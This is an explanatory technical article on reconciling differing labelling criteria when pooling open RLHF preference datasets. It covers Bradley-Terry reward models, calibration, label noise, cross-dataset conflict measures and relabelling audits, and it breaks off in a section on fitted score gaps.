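# Reconciling incompatible preference criteria when pooling open comparison datasets

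## What the open preference datasets ask their labellers

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it and a label marking one response as better. Developers of AI language models use these pairs to adjust a model after its initial training. They first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

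Comparisons are expensive to collect, so developers often pool datasets that others have published, training one reward model on the mixture. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) pooled 749,702 pairs from four sources: GPT-4's scores for chatbot answers, votes on Reddit comments, human judgments of summaries, and the choices of paid workers who chatted with an AI assistant.

"Better" means something different in each of these sources. The paid workers were told to pick the more helpful response, GPT-4 marked answers against written standards, and Reddit's users had no instructions. In one open collection outside this pool, workers had to pick the more harmful response. A dataset's criterion is the standard its labellers apply, and its labelling convention is that criterion together with who judged, the scale and the handling of ties. Some developers pool across conventions and accept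 one blended score. Others train a separate model for each criterion, give one model several outputs, tell the model which criterion applies, or relabel all the data to one standard. The choice depends a good deal on what the labels originally recorded.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, where higher scores predict that people would like the response more. Builders usually start from an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation at the end of the response into the score. They can use the score in best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n responses and the software keeps the highest-scoring one, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

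In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the reason for collecting comparisons. People can judge which of two answers is better even when they can't write the better one, and a poem or a tone of voice has no correct answer to check against.

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to one prompt. The probability that a labeller prefers A is then

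P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a large gap gives a probability close to 0 or 1. The Bradley-Terry loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

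Suppose the model scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a labeller would choose A 69% of the time. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller chose B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training shifts the scores to lower the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is equal in size to the probability the model gave the rejected response, so training widens the gap a little in the first case, where the gradient's size is 0.31, and narrows it a lot in the second, where it is 0.69.

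The probability depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The formula also has no term for the criterion the labeller used. It treats both a Reddit vote and a paid worker's verdict on harm as "this response beat that one", and the model has to fit both with the same function r. According to Lambert, that one score combines helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and the interface.

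### Preference accuracy and calibration error

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs (pairs not used in training) on which the reward model scores the labeller's preferred response higher. Guessing yields 50%, and 100% is out of reach on most datasets because people disagree. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers at the AI company Anthropic agreed with the company's paid workers on only about 63% of comparisons. Accuracy measures agreement with one dataset's labellers under that dataset's labelling convention, so a model may gain on one test set for the same reason that it loses on another.

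Accuracy ignores how sure the model was. Calibration error is the gap between a reward model's confidence and the rate at which it is right. On any pair, the model's confidence in its own pick is σ of the absolute score gap, which is never below 0.5. To compute the expected calibration error, sort N held-out pairs into M bins by confidence and take

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|,

where the sum runs over the bins, nₘ is the number of pairs in bin m, accₘ is the model's accuracy on those pairs and confₘ is its average confidence on them. Take 1,000 pairs in two bins. On 400 of them the model has an average confidence of 0.60 and picks correctly 58% of the time; on the other 600 it has a confidence of 0.90 and picks correctly 80% of the time. The error is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.068, and nearly all of it comes from overconfidence on the pairs the model found easy.

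Bai and colleagues plotted the same comparison as a curve of accuracy against the score gap Δ, alongside the ideal line 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). They cared about the match because reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards, so a developer who sees a language model gain 0.8 in reward wants to know that people really would prefer the new version about 69% of the time. They add that the scores can be trusted in this way only for responses like those in the training data, and not once optimisation pushes scores much higher.

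### Paid workers and two opposite questions

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") consists of two collections. In both, workers chatted with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each turn they chose between two responses, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. In the helpfulness collection, workers asked for help, advice or the completion of a text task, and had to choose the "more helpful and honest" response. In the red-teaming collection, workers attacked the model to expose its faults, under instructions headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", and had to choose the *more harmful* response.

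Red-teaming workers select the more harmful response, so anybody who wants a reward model to favour harmlessness has to reverse the label. The response then labelled "preferred" may still be bad. Each conversation also continues from the worker's pick, so helpfulness conversations tend to improve as they go on while red-teaming conversations deteriorate. Bai and colleagues believed that this difference made it harder to train a model that is both helpful and harmless, and they advised others who care about harmlessness to let workers pick the better response.

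The helpfulness and harmfulness criteria overlap. Anthropic mostly left workers to decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but the longer instructions for the helpfulness task told them never to reward invented facts, fabricated web addresses or an assistant that pretends to have a family. The instructions also said that an assistant should politely refuse to help with something highly inappropriate, so a refusal can win under the helpfulness criterion. A message to the regular workers suggested counting factual inaccuracy as a harm, so a wrong answer could lose in either collection. One of the message's sample probes was to ask why it is important to add machine screws when cooking pasta, in the hope that the assistant would object.

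Workers marked how strongly they preferred their choice on a scale that, according to Lambert, had eight points and no option for a tie. The instructions told them to use the middle buttons when two responses were equally good or equally bad. Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison at the weakest strength and weighted the rest equally, so near-ties are missing and the remaining labels don't show how strong each preference was. That left about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming ones. In the last phase, some workers could also rewrite a response, and the dataset records the rewrite as preferred to the original.

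When Anthropic first reviewed the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. The company judged workers by the quality of their side of the conversation, assuming that people who write well also judge well, and did not filter them on agreement with anyone else's labels. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF has probably learned some of those 20 people's tastes.

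### A judge model's marks and Reddit's votes

Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of human labellers. They took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 marked the four responses side by side, giving each a score from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not harmlessness. It was given a written standard for every score and wrote a short rationale for its marks. Truthfulness meant consistency with the facts and the prompt, and honesty meant admitting uncertainty where it existed.

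A Bradley-Terry model cannot use sixteen marks per instruction directly, so for their main reward model Cui and colleagues averaged the four marks of each response and counted the response with the higher average as the winner. Averaging lets a high mark on one aspect make up for a low mark on another. A response with 5 for instruction following and helpfulness but 3 for truthfulness and honesty ties with a response that earned 4 on everything, and a slightly more eager wrong answer would beat the response with all 4s. Four responses make six possible pairs per instruction, or about 383,800 in all. The training set has 340,025, about 11% fewer, which would fit a rule that drops pairs with equal averages.

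Averaging the aspect marks is a choice that affects the labels. GPT-4 had also given the same responses an overall mark from 1 to 10 while writing a critique of each, and Cui and colleagues trained a second reward model on those marks instead of the averages. The two models did about equally well on three sets of human comparisons. On a fourth, from OpenAI's WebGPT project, which neither model had trained on, the model trained on averages reached 65.2% accuracy and the one trained on overall marks reached 62.0%. Some of that gap may come from procedure, since GPT-4 saw all four responses together when it marked the aspects but only one at a time when it gave the overall mark.

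Many developers use neither version. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a common conversion in which the highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and a random pick from the other three becomes the rejected one. *Helpful or Safe?* objects that a single verdict like this has to pick a winner even when helpfulness and safety conflict, so it contains a value judgment that the separate marks had left open. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds that GPT-4, the judge here, tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models whose answers it marked.

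Nobody put any question to the people behind the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, or SHP. Stanford researchers built it from Reddit, a site where users post questions and vote other users' comments up or down. A comment's score is one, plus its upvotes, minus its downvotes. Comparing two scores directly would be unfair, because a comment that went up early has had more time and more readers. The researchers therefore kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. If a comment from eleven o'clock has 60 points and one from nine o'clock has 40, the later comment overcame a handicap and counts as preferred. With the times swapped, the 60 points could be a mere effect of exposure, and the pair is useless. (One line of the dataset card, the numbered selection rule, gives the order the other way round. The card's summary and its definition of the time-gap field both have the winner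 as the later comment, which is the only order that makes the argument work.)

SHP contains 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, ranging from cooking and legal advice to physics and science fiction. The researchers chose forums where they expected users to value helpful answers, required a score of at least 10 for the post and 2 for each comment, and left out edited posts and adult content. They interpret votes as a measure of helpfulness, but an upvote may also reward wit or agreement, and according to the dataset card, the preferred comment need not be the more factual one. Scores are also public, and people are more likely to upvote what others have already upvoted, so the votes are not independent. According to the card, a model trained on one forum predicts poorly on an unrelated one, which suggests that even within SHP "better" varies with the audience. Before pooling,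 Cui and colleagues kept only pairs in which one score was more than twice the other, and at most five pairs per post.

### Contract annotators, safety labels and public votes

Four more sources appear regularly in pooled training sets. For HelpSteer2-Preference, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang and colleagues had three to five contract annotators compare each pair on a seven-option scale, with three strengths of preference in either direction and a last option for two invalid responses. The guidelines ranked instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and favoured the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. For its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the scale, filtered out unsafe prompts, and hired annotators with relevant degrees, programming jobs or fluency in the language for the specialist parts. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues,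 2024), from Peking University, concentrates on unsafe prompts and has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness on the same pairs. The idea comes from a sibling project, *Safe RLHF* (2023), which separated the two so that workers need not weigh one against the other, but Ji and colleagues also collected single labels that require workers to do so. In their harmlessness data, the response marked as the winner is the *more harmful* one, because the data train a cost model, a separate model that scores how harmful a response is. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two models, and vote for one or declare a tie, with each visitor deciding what counts as better.

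| Dataset | Criterion | Judge | Scale | Ties | Size | Prompt source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | More helpful and honest | Paid crowdworkers | Strength of preference, then reduced to one winner | Weakest preferences dropped | About 118,000 pairs | Workers' own requests |
| HH-RLHF, red-teaming | More harmful | Paid crowdworkers | Same | Same | About 44,000 pairs | Workers' attempts to provoke harm |
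| UltraFeedback | Average of four aspects, none of them harmlessness | GPT-4 | 1 to 5 per aspect | Equal averages have no winner | 340,025 pairs | Six public instruction datasets |
| SHP | Higher Reddit score despite a later posting time | Reddit users | Upvotes minus downvotes, plus one | None, as the winner needs a higher score | 385,563 pairs | Posts in 18 subreddits |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Overall quality, by ranked priorities | 3 to 5 contract annotators | −3 to 3 without a zero | Averages that round to zero dropped | 7,118 pairs | ShareGPT, chats that ChatGPT users shared |
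| HelpSteer3-Preference | Same, with extra rules for code and language | 3 to 5 contract annotators, many of them specialists | Same | Published, but left out of training | 40,476 pairs | WildChat (a larger, newer chat collection) and ShareGPT |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and one combined label | Human annotators working with AI | One winner per criterion, plus a harmful-or-harmless label | Every pair has a winner | 166,800 pairs | Mostly model-written, by category of harm |
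| Chatbot Arena | Whatever the visitor prefers | Website visitors | A vote for either side | A tie is a valid vote | Grows with use | Visitors' own prompts |

The last column matters as much as the criterion, because in most of these datasets the criterion varies with the kind of prompt. Harm labels come from prompts written to cause harm, and helpfulness labels come mostly from ordinary requests. A developer who pools HH-RLHF with SHP and HelpSteer3 has hardly any harm labels for ordinary questions, such as one about raspberries, and few helpfulness labels for harmful ones, such as one about robbing a bank. The open datasets mostly lack overlap, the condition that every criterion covers every kind of prompt in the training data. PKU-SafeRLHF comes closest because it applies both criteria to the same pairs, but language models wrote more than three quarters of its prompts from a list of 19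 kinds of harm.

Some of the variation in labels is noise. Wang and colleagues measured it for HelpSteer2-Preference with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw votes. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three closest votes on each pair and dropped pairs with a wide spread, and to 0.878 after they also dropped pairs whose votes averaged zero. Removing votes that disagree is bound to raise agreement, and the final figure describes only the pairs that were easy to agree on.

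Other variation is systematic, and it can appear even when the question and the scale stay the same. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from the contractor Scale AI, who rated the general, science and code prompts, mostly judged one response or the other clearly "better". Annotators from a second contractor, Translated, who rated the multilingual prompts, mostly gave ratings near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give decisive ratings, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and the responses closer in quality. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the contractors worked on different prompts.

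### One pair under three conventions

In an invented prompt, a man writes that his neighbour's rooster wakes him at five every morning and asks how to shut it up for good. Response A opens with "Soup." It adds that if the neighbour objects, a dark box overnight will keep the bird quiet until eight, and that this works every time. Response B apologises that it cannot help with anything that might hurt an animal and suggests calling the local council.

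A worker in HH-RLHF's helpfulness collection would probably choose A. The joke is rude, but the box is a usable suggestion, and the request is hardly bad enough to trigger the rule about polite refusals. A red-teaming worker would also choose A, but as the more harmful response, because it jokes about killing somebody else's animal. After the reversal, B is the preferred response. This is a label conflict, in which two conventions give opposite labels to the same kind of pair and neither worker has made a mistake. More votes on the same pair would average away random labelling error, but more red-teaming workers would presumably go on choosing A.

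Under UltraFeedback's method, GPT-4 might give A 4 for both instruction following and helpfulness, but 2 for both truthfulness and honesty, because dark boxes do not work every time. B might get 1, 1, 5 and 5 on the same criteria. Both responses average 3, so they tie and the reward model has no preference to learn from the pair.

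## How far the datasets contradict one another

The conflict was easy to see in the rooster example because one pair was labeled under three conventions. Real datasets rarely share pairs. Anthropic's workers and Reddit's users judged entirely different pairs, so researchers can only infer whether the two groups disagree. A reward model trained on one dataset often does badly on another, but label conflict is only one of four possible causes.

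### Four causes of a mismatch

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a preference dataset into three steps: somebody writes a prompt, a model or a person produces two responses, and somebody picks one. Two datasets can differ at any of these steps, and labellers can also make mistakes.

| Cause | What differs | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Random label error | Nothing systematic | A second label under the same convention often differs, and in no particular direction |
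| Different prompts | The questions people ask | A model trained on one dataset does little better than guess on the other, and the gap closes when the training data cover both kinds of prompt |
| Different response styles | The ways in which paired responses vary | A feature such as formality separates the responses in one dataset and hardly varies in the other |
| Label conflict | The choice itself | The two conventions give opposite labels to the same pairs, or to pairs alike in every relevant way |

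Response style is the easiest of these causes to overlook. PRISM and Community Alignment both contain conversations about values, and both gave annotators the same instruction. PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models, and its pairs differ mostly in tone, style and whether the model engages with the subject. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, so its pairs differ in content, such as whether an answer focuses on the environment. If the responses in a dataset's pairs never differ in formality, its labels can't show whether annotators prefer formal responses. Movva and colleagues therefore separate a dataset's measurable preferences, the features that vary within its pairs, from its expressed preferences, the features that predict the labels.

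### What random errors do to a reward model

Random errors leave a recognisable trace. Suppose labellers would choose response A with probability q, and a fraction p of all labels then flips at random. The share of labels in favour of A becomes

q′ = p + (1 − 2p)q.

If a share q = 0.8 of labels favor response A and a share p = 0.3 of all labels are flipped at random, the share favoring A falls to q′ = 0.62. A keeps its majority as long as fewer than half the labels flip, but the fitted Bradley-Terry score gap shrinks from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. Random errors below that rate therefore make a reward model less confident without changing which response it ranks first.

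Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, ran this experiment on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of Chatbot Arena votes, with reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. After they flipped 30% of the labels, the models kept more than 90% of their peak accuracy in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The worst result was 78.9%, for a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. The predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5, as the formula implies. On UltraFeedback the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the model had been overconfident.

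Probabilities collapsed fastest for HH-RLHF and the Arena votes, and Shen and colleagues take this as a hint that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with. This is weak evidence, because models trained on the Arena votes kept 92% to 95% of their accuracy despite the collapse. Response similarity gives a better reason to expect noise in HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues compared the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of the two responses in each pair and found many more near-duplicates in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. A choice between two near-identical answers is close to random. Training only on dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

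Neither measure detects label conflict between datasets. A dataset may withstand label flipping because its labels are very consistent, but those labels may just as consistently contradict another dataset's.

Real mistakes may also be less random than the formula assumes, and mistakes that lean in one direction look much like a different criterion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two datasets and found that annotators' inconsistency systematically leaned in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

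### Training on one dataset and testing on the others

The most direct test for conflict is to train a reward model on each dataset and measure its accuracy on the test pairs of all the others, which requires no new labels. Accuracy near 50% means the model learned nothing useful for the other dataset, while accuracy far below 50% means it learned something the other labellers reject.

In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter model separately on each of five sources: the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF, the crowdsourced OpenAssistant conversations, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. Training on a single source reduced accuracy on the others. On the harmlessness test, training on harmlessness data shifted the model's score gaps in one direction, while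 training on any of the other four sources shifted them in a different direction. This fits the familiar conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

Zeng and colleagues also averaged the scores of the five single-source models and tested the average on each source. For each source, the table compares this average with the model trained on that source alone, at two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

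| Test set | 7B, own source | 7B, average of five | 13B, own source | 13B, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 73.1% | 61.9% | 75.3% | 56.0% |
| Harmlessness | 74.8% | 54.2% | 74.8% | 49.4% |
| OpenAssistant | 63.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% | 56.4% |
| WebGPT | 67.1% | 55.2% | 67.1% | 59.3% |
| Summaries | 68.7% | 63.6% | 71.2% | 46.0% |

Zeng and colleagues read the low averages as a sign that the preferences conflict, but the averages could have other causes. The five models' scores differ widely in mean and spread, so the model with the largest scores can dominate the sum even on prompts unlike its training data. A single model they trained on all five sources did far better than the average, which would be odd if the labels mostly contradicted one another.

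The 46.0% on summaries is about 3.6 standard errors below chance on 2,000 pairs, but this reversal doesn't come from the data, since the 7B models reached 63.6% on the same test. Another model in the study scored 46.8% on harmlessness before any preference training, also about three standard errors below chance. An untrained output layer may, for example, happen to favour short answers and lose a few points that way. Only a much larger shortfall would be good evidence that one group of labellers rejects what another prefers.

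Shen and colleagues found a similar lack of transfer on RewardBench, a public benchmark that checks how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Training on UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat tasks, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety, whatever the sample size, and 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Reward models seem to learn mainly what their training prompts cover. Differences in prompts could therefore cause this lack of transfer even if all the labellers would agree on every pair.

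### Comparing one feature across datasets

A model's accuracy on another dataset doesn't show why it succeeds or fails there. Movva and colleagues looked for the reasons by describing how the two responses in each pair differ, then checking which descriptions predict the label.

The method first computes an embedding of each response, a list of 1,536 numbers, and subtracts one from the other. The result captures how the responses differ, but people can't interpret it, so the next step is to train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network learns 32 features and rebuilds each difference from about four of them, so each feature tends to stand for one recognisable contrast. A feature's value is positive when response A shows more of it and negative when B does. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs with large values and writes a description, such as "refuses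 user's request". Another model applies that description to 300 new pairs, and the description is kept only if the model's answers correlate with the feature's values.

The last step is a regression on the labels:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. Many labellers like longer answers, and without the length term every feature that goes with length would take credit for that. Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate, the predicted chance that a response wins when it shows the feature rather than its rival, at equal length. They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing most questions with an objectively correct answer.

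| Topic | Chatbot Arena | Reddit (SHP) | HH-RLHF | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Refuses the request: −31% | No matching feature | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing: −14% | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying briefly: +44% |
| Jokes | No matching feature | Joke or one-liner instead of guidance: +3% | No matching feature | No matching feature |
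| Informality | No matching feature | Informal language or slang: +7% | Neutral tone without profanity: +14% | Neutral, formal tone: +9% |
| Uncertainty | Cautious, noncommittal framing: −21% | Definitive answer: +8% | Expresses uncertainty or deflects: −14% | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering: −10% |

The gaps arise because each dataset has its own autoencoder, which finds only features that vary within that dataset. To compare the datasets on the same features, Movva and colleagues chose twelve general ones and had GPT-5 mini judge which response showed each feature more, on 10,000 random pairs per dataset. They then ran the same regression on these judgments. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of it. A critical stance that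 stresses harms and drawbacks helped on Reddit and hurt in Community Alignment. Overall, preferences in Reddit and Arena tended to be the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment.

Labellers in all four datasets in the table disliked hedging, so a developer who pools them would probably find more agreement about hedging than about jokes. PRISM's annotators also disliked definitive opinions, by 8%, but PRISM's prompts are about subjects such as abortion and religion, where an answer can be balanced without being evasive.

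Refusals provide the strongest evidence of a conflict, but that evidence is incomplete. Arena's voters penalised refusals by 31%. When Movva and colleagues inspected the pairs with the largest feature values, they found that the model had correctly refused a toxic request and the voter had chosen the response that complied. In HH-RLHF, there was a 14% penalty for engaging with a violent or illegal request, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, there was a 34% penalty for fulfilling a harmful one. The effects have opposite signs, but the requests also differ to some extent. The Arena examples that Movva and colleagues print are mostly sexual or grotesque fiction, and the same person might want a chatbot to write about a cannibal plane-crash survivor but refuse to help with a burglary. The judge model compares one feature across datasets but can't hold the prompt fixed.

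Movva and colleagues note that the features correlate with choices and may not cause them. Responses that stressed sustainability lost 34% in Community Alignment. The examples suggest that these responses did not fit the request. For instance, people asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and one of the answers told them to visit a thrift shop. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the dataset's annotators placed themselves in the centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to mark down sustainability even in a conversation about sustainability.

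The feature descriptions are also rough. On Reddit, two similar ones had opposite effects at equal length: "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" gained 29%, while "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lost 10%. The 3% gain for jokes may be noise, since fifteen of the 25 Reddit features had larger effects and only twelve were statistically significant.

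The features leave much of the variation in the labels unexplained. Movva and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.672 for the features, against 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing scores 0.5. On HH-RLHF the features reached only 0.587, against 0.789 for the reward model. The method does not use the prompt, which may matter more on HH-RLHF because whether a refusal is right depends on the request. Movva and colleagues also analysed HH-RLHF as one dataset, so a feature that makes a response more likely to be preferred in the helpfulness half and less likely in the harmlessness half could show no overall effect.

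### Scoring the conflict between qualities

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, reduce conflict to a number. Their Alignment Dimension Conflict (ADC) applies to a dataset whose pairs fall into n groups, one for each quality, such as honesty or tone. They first train a reward model on everything and record its accuracy u on each group. They then make n copies, train copy i further on group i alone, and record the new accuracy ū on every group. The score is

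ADC = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σ_(s≠i) min(ūᵢₛ − uₛ, 0)² / (n − 1) ].

The formula counts gains as zero and squares losses, so an improvement on one quality can't offset a loss on another, and one large loss counts for more than several small ones with the same total. Suppose the qualities are honesty, tone and depth. Extra training on honesty lowers accuracy on tone by 6 points and raises it on depth by 2, which contributes (36 + 0)/2 = 18. Extra training on tone lowers accuracy on honesty by 4 points and on depth by 2, which contributes (16 + 4)/2 = 10. Extra training on depth lowers accuracy on honesty by 8 points and doesn't change it on tone, which contributes (64 + 0)/2 = 32. The ADC is the average of 18, 10 and 32, which is 20.

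Wu and colleagues measured an ADC of 85.04 for HH-RLHF, which has two qualities (helpfulness and harmlessness), and 67.23 for UltraFeedback, which has four. Because they express the changes in per cent, the square root of the score gives a typical loss of about 9 per cent for HH-RLHF and 8 per cent for UltraFeedback.

Wu and colleagues then rebuilt UltraFeedback to lower the score. GPT-4 read 400 pairs and named the quality that made one response better in each. It merged the resulting 37 names into six that overlapped as little as possible: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. When GPT-4 chose a quality for each pair from the list, it favoured those that came early, so they had it score both responses on every quality and assigned the pair to the one with the widest gap. The resulting dataset, Hummer, has 46,000 pairs and an ADC of 14.35. A stricter version, Hummer-F,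 leaves out pairs with small or ambiguous gaps and scores 12.92, or 9.62 when training also samples more from the qualities on which the model lags. Wu and colleagues describe the reduction as eight- to tenfold, but by their own figures it is roughly five- to ninefold. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 68.3% with UltraFeedback to 72.1% with Hummer-F and the adjusted sampling.

They also tested jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. For HH-RLHF, extra training on helpfulness raised that rate by 6.2 points, and extra training on harmlessness cut it by 22.5. For Hummer, the largest rise after extra training on any quality was 3.8 points. The HH-RLHF result is good evidence that its two halves have opposite effects on how a model handles jailbreak prompts.

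However, the ADC has a serious weakness as a measure of label conflict. The extra training ran for 4,000 steps, after an initial 1,000 on the whole dataset. A network trained for that long on one kind of example tends to get worse at others, even if the new labels don't contradict the old ones. A high ADC may therefore reflect forgetting, different prompts or conflict. Hummer's low score is also partly due to how it was built. Wu and colleagues first dropped the pairs on which UltraFeedback's marks were close, which were more than half. They then filed each remaining pair under the quality that separated its responses most clearly, which ignores the qualities on which the other response may have been better. None of the six qualities is harmlessness, so Hummer shows little about the conflict that causes the most trouble in HH-RLHF.

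### Labelling the same pairs again

A second label on the same pair removes differences of prompt and style at a stroke. To separate conflict from error, a researcher needs two kinds of second label: one under the original instructions and one under the other dataset's. Let d be the share of pairs on which two labels under the same instructions disagree, and D the share on which labels under different instructions disagree. If errors are random and the conventions truly conflict on a share c of the pairs, then

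D = (1 − c)d + c(1 − d), so c = (D − d) / (1 − 2d).

With d = 0.18 and D = 0.31, the conflict share is 0.13/0.64, or about 20%. Treating d as zero would give 31%, which overstates the share by about half.

Audits of HH-RLHF's labels can be used to estimate d, because they all roughly follow the dataset's own criteria. For *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), three members of a research lab relabelled 80 helpfulness and 80 harmlessness pairs, using their own sense of the two words as Anthropic's workers had. By majority vote, they preferred the rejected response in 25% of pairs and judged both responses bad in another 25%. So they reversed at least a third of the labels on pairs where they picked a winner, which is close to the 37% of comparisons on which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the company's workers.

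Two other audits used models in place of people. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found that an open reward model disagreed with 26% of HH-RLHF's labels even after training on them. The study also had GPT-4 Turbo mark each response as helpful or not and harmless or not, and on 73% of pairs the marks favored neither response. On the rest, they favored the human-preferred response in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had matched the human label both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but in only 34% of those where it had matched neither time. When both models disagree with a human label, the label may be wrong or the models may share a bias. GPT-4 Turbo also applied one fixed rule when helpfulness and harmlessness favored different responses, whereas Anthropic's workers had answered a separate question in each half of the dataset. Some of what the audit counts as resistance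 to the labels may therefore be a difference in criteria.

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the test pairs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found errors in 18.4% of a random sample and confirmed 191 errors among 450 pairs that an automatic method had flagged as suspicious. Two more models then judged the same pairs. At least two of the three judges confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. The judges differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong, so a single judge's error rate partly depends on how strict that judge is.

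Three annotators for *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) checked the facts in 50 of HH-RLHF's chosen answers and found more than 40% of them incorrect. The labels may still be right, because the rejected answers may have been worse, but a model can learn to reward false statements when workers choose the better of two bad answers.

None of these audits applies another dataset's instructions, so none of them estimates D. PKU-SafeRLHF comes closest, with helpfulness and harmlessness labels on the same pairs, but it doesn't compare Reddit's or Arena's conventions with Anthropic's. The experiment would be simple to run on HH-RLHF, though noise makes it expensive. If d is 37%, as in Anthropic's comparison, and D came out at 45%, the formula would give a conflict share of 0.08/0.26, or 31%. With 500 pairs for each rate, the standard error on that share would be about 9 points. Reducing it to 4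 points would take roughly 2,600 pairs for each rate, each with a fresh human judgment.

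## What a single score learns from contradictory labels

Suppose an audit found a pair on which two conventions disagree, and a developer still trained one reward model on both sets of labels. Movva and colleagues warn that mixing datasets may give a model contradictory signals in this way. The Bradley-Terry loss determines what the model learns from these signals.

### The gap on a pair that both sources labelled

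Let source 1 supply a share w of the labels on the pair and source 2 the rest, and let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which their labellers prefer response A. The pooled rate is p = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂. With Δ for the score gap r(A) − r(B), the average loss is

L(Δ) = −p ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p) ln σ(−Δ).

Its derivative is σ(Δ) − p, which is zero when

Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The fitted gap is the log-odds of the pooled preference rate, p. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) derive the same identity between the gap and the observed rate in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. The sources affect the gap only through p. Suppose A wins 90% of the time under helpfulness and 20% of the time under harmlessness.

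| Labels on the pair | A's pooled win rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 90% | 2.20 |
| Three helpfulness to one harmlessness | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| Equal numbers | 55% | 0.20 |
| One helpfulness to three harmlessness | 37.5% | −0.51 |
| Harmlessness only | 20% | −1.39 |

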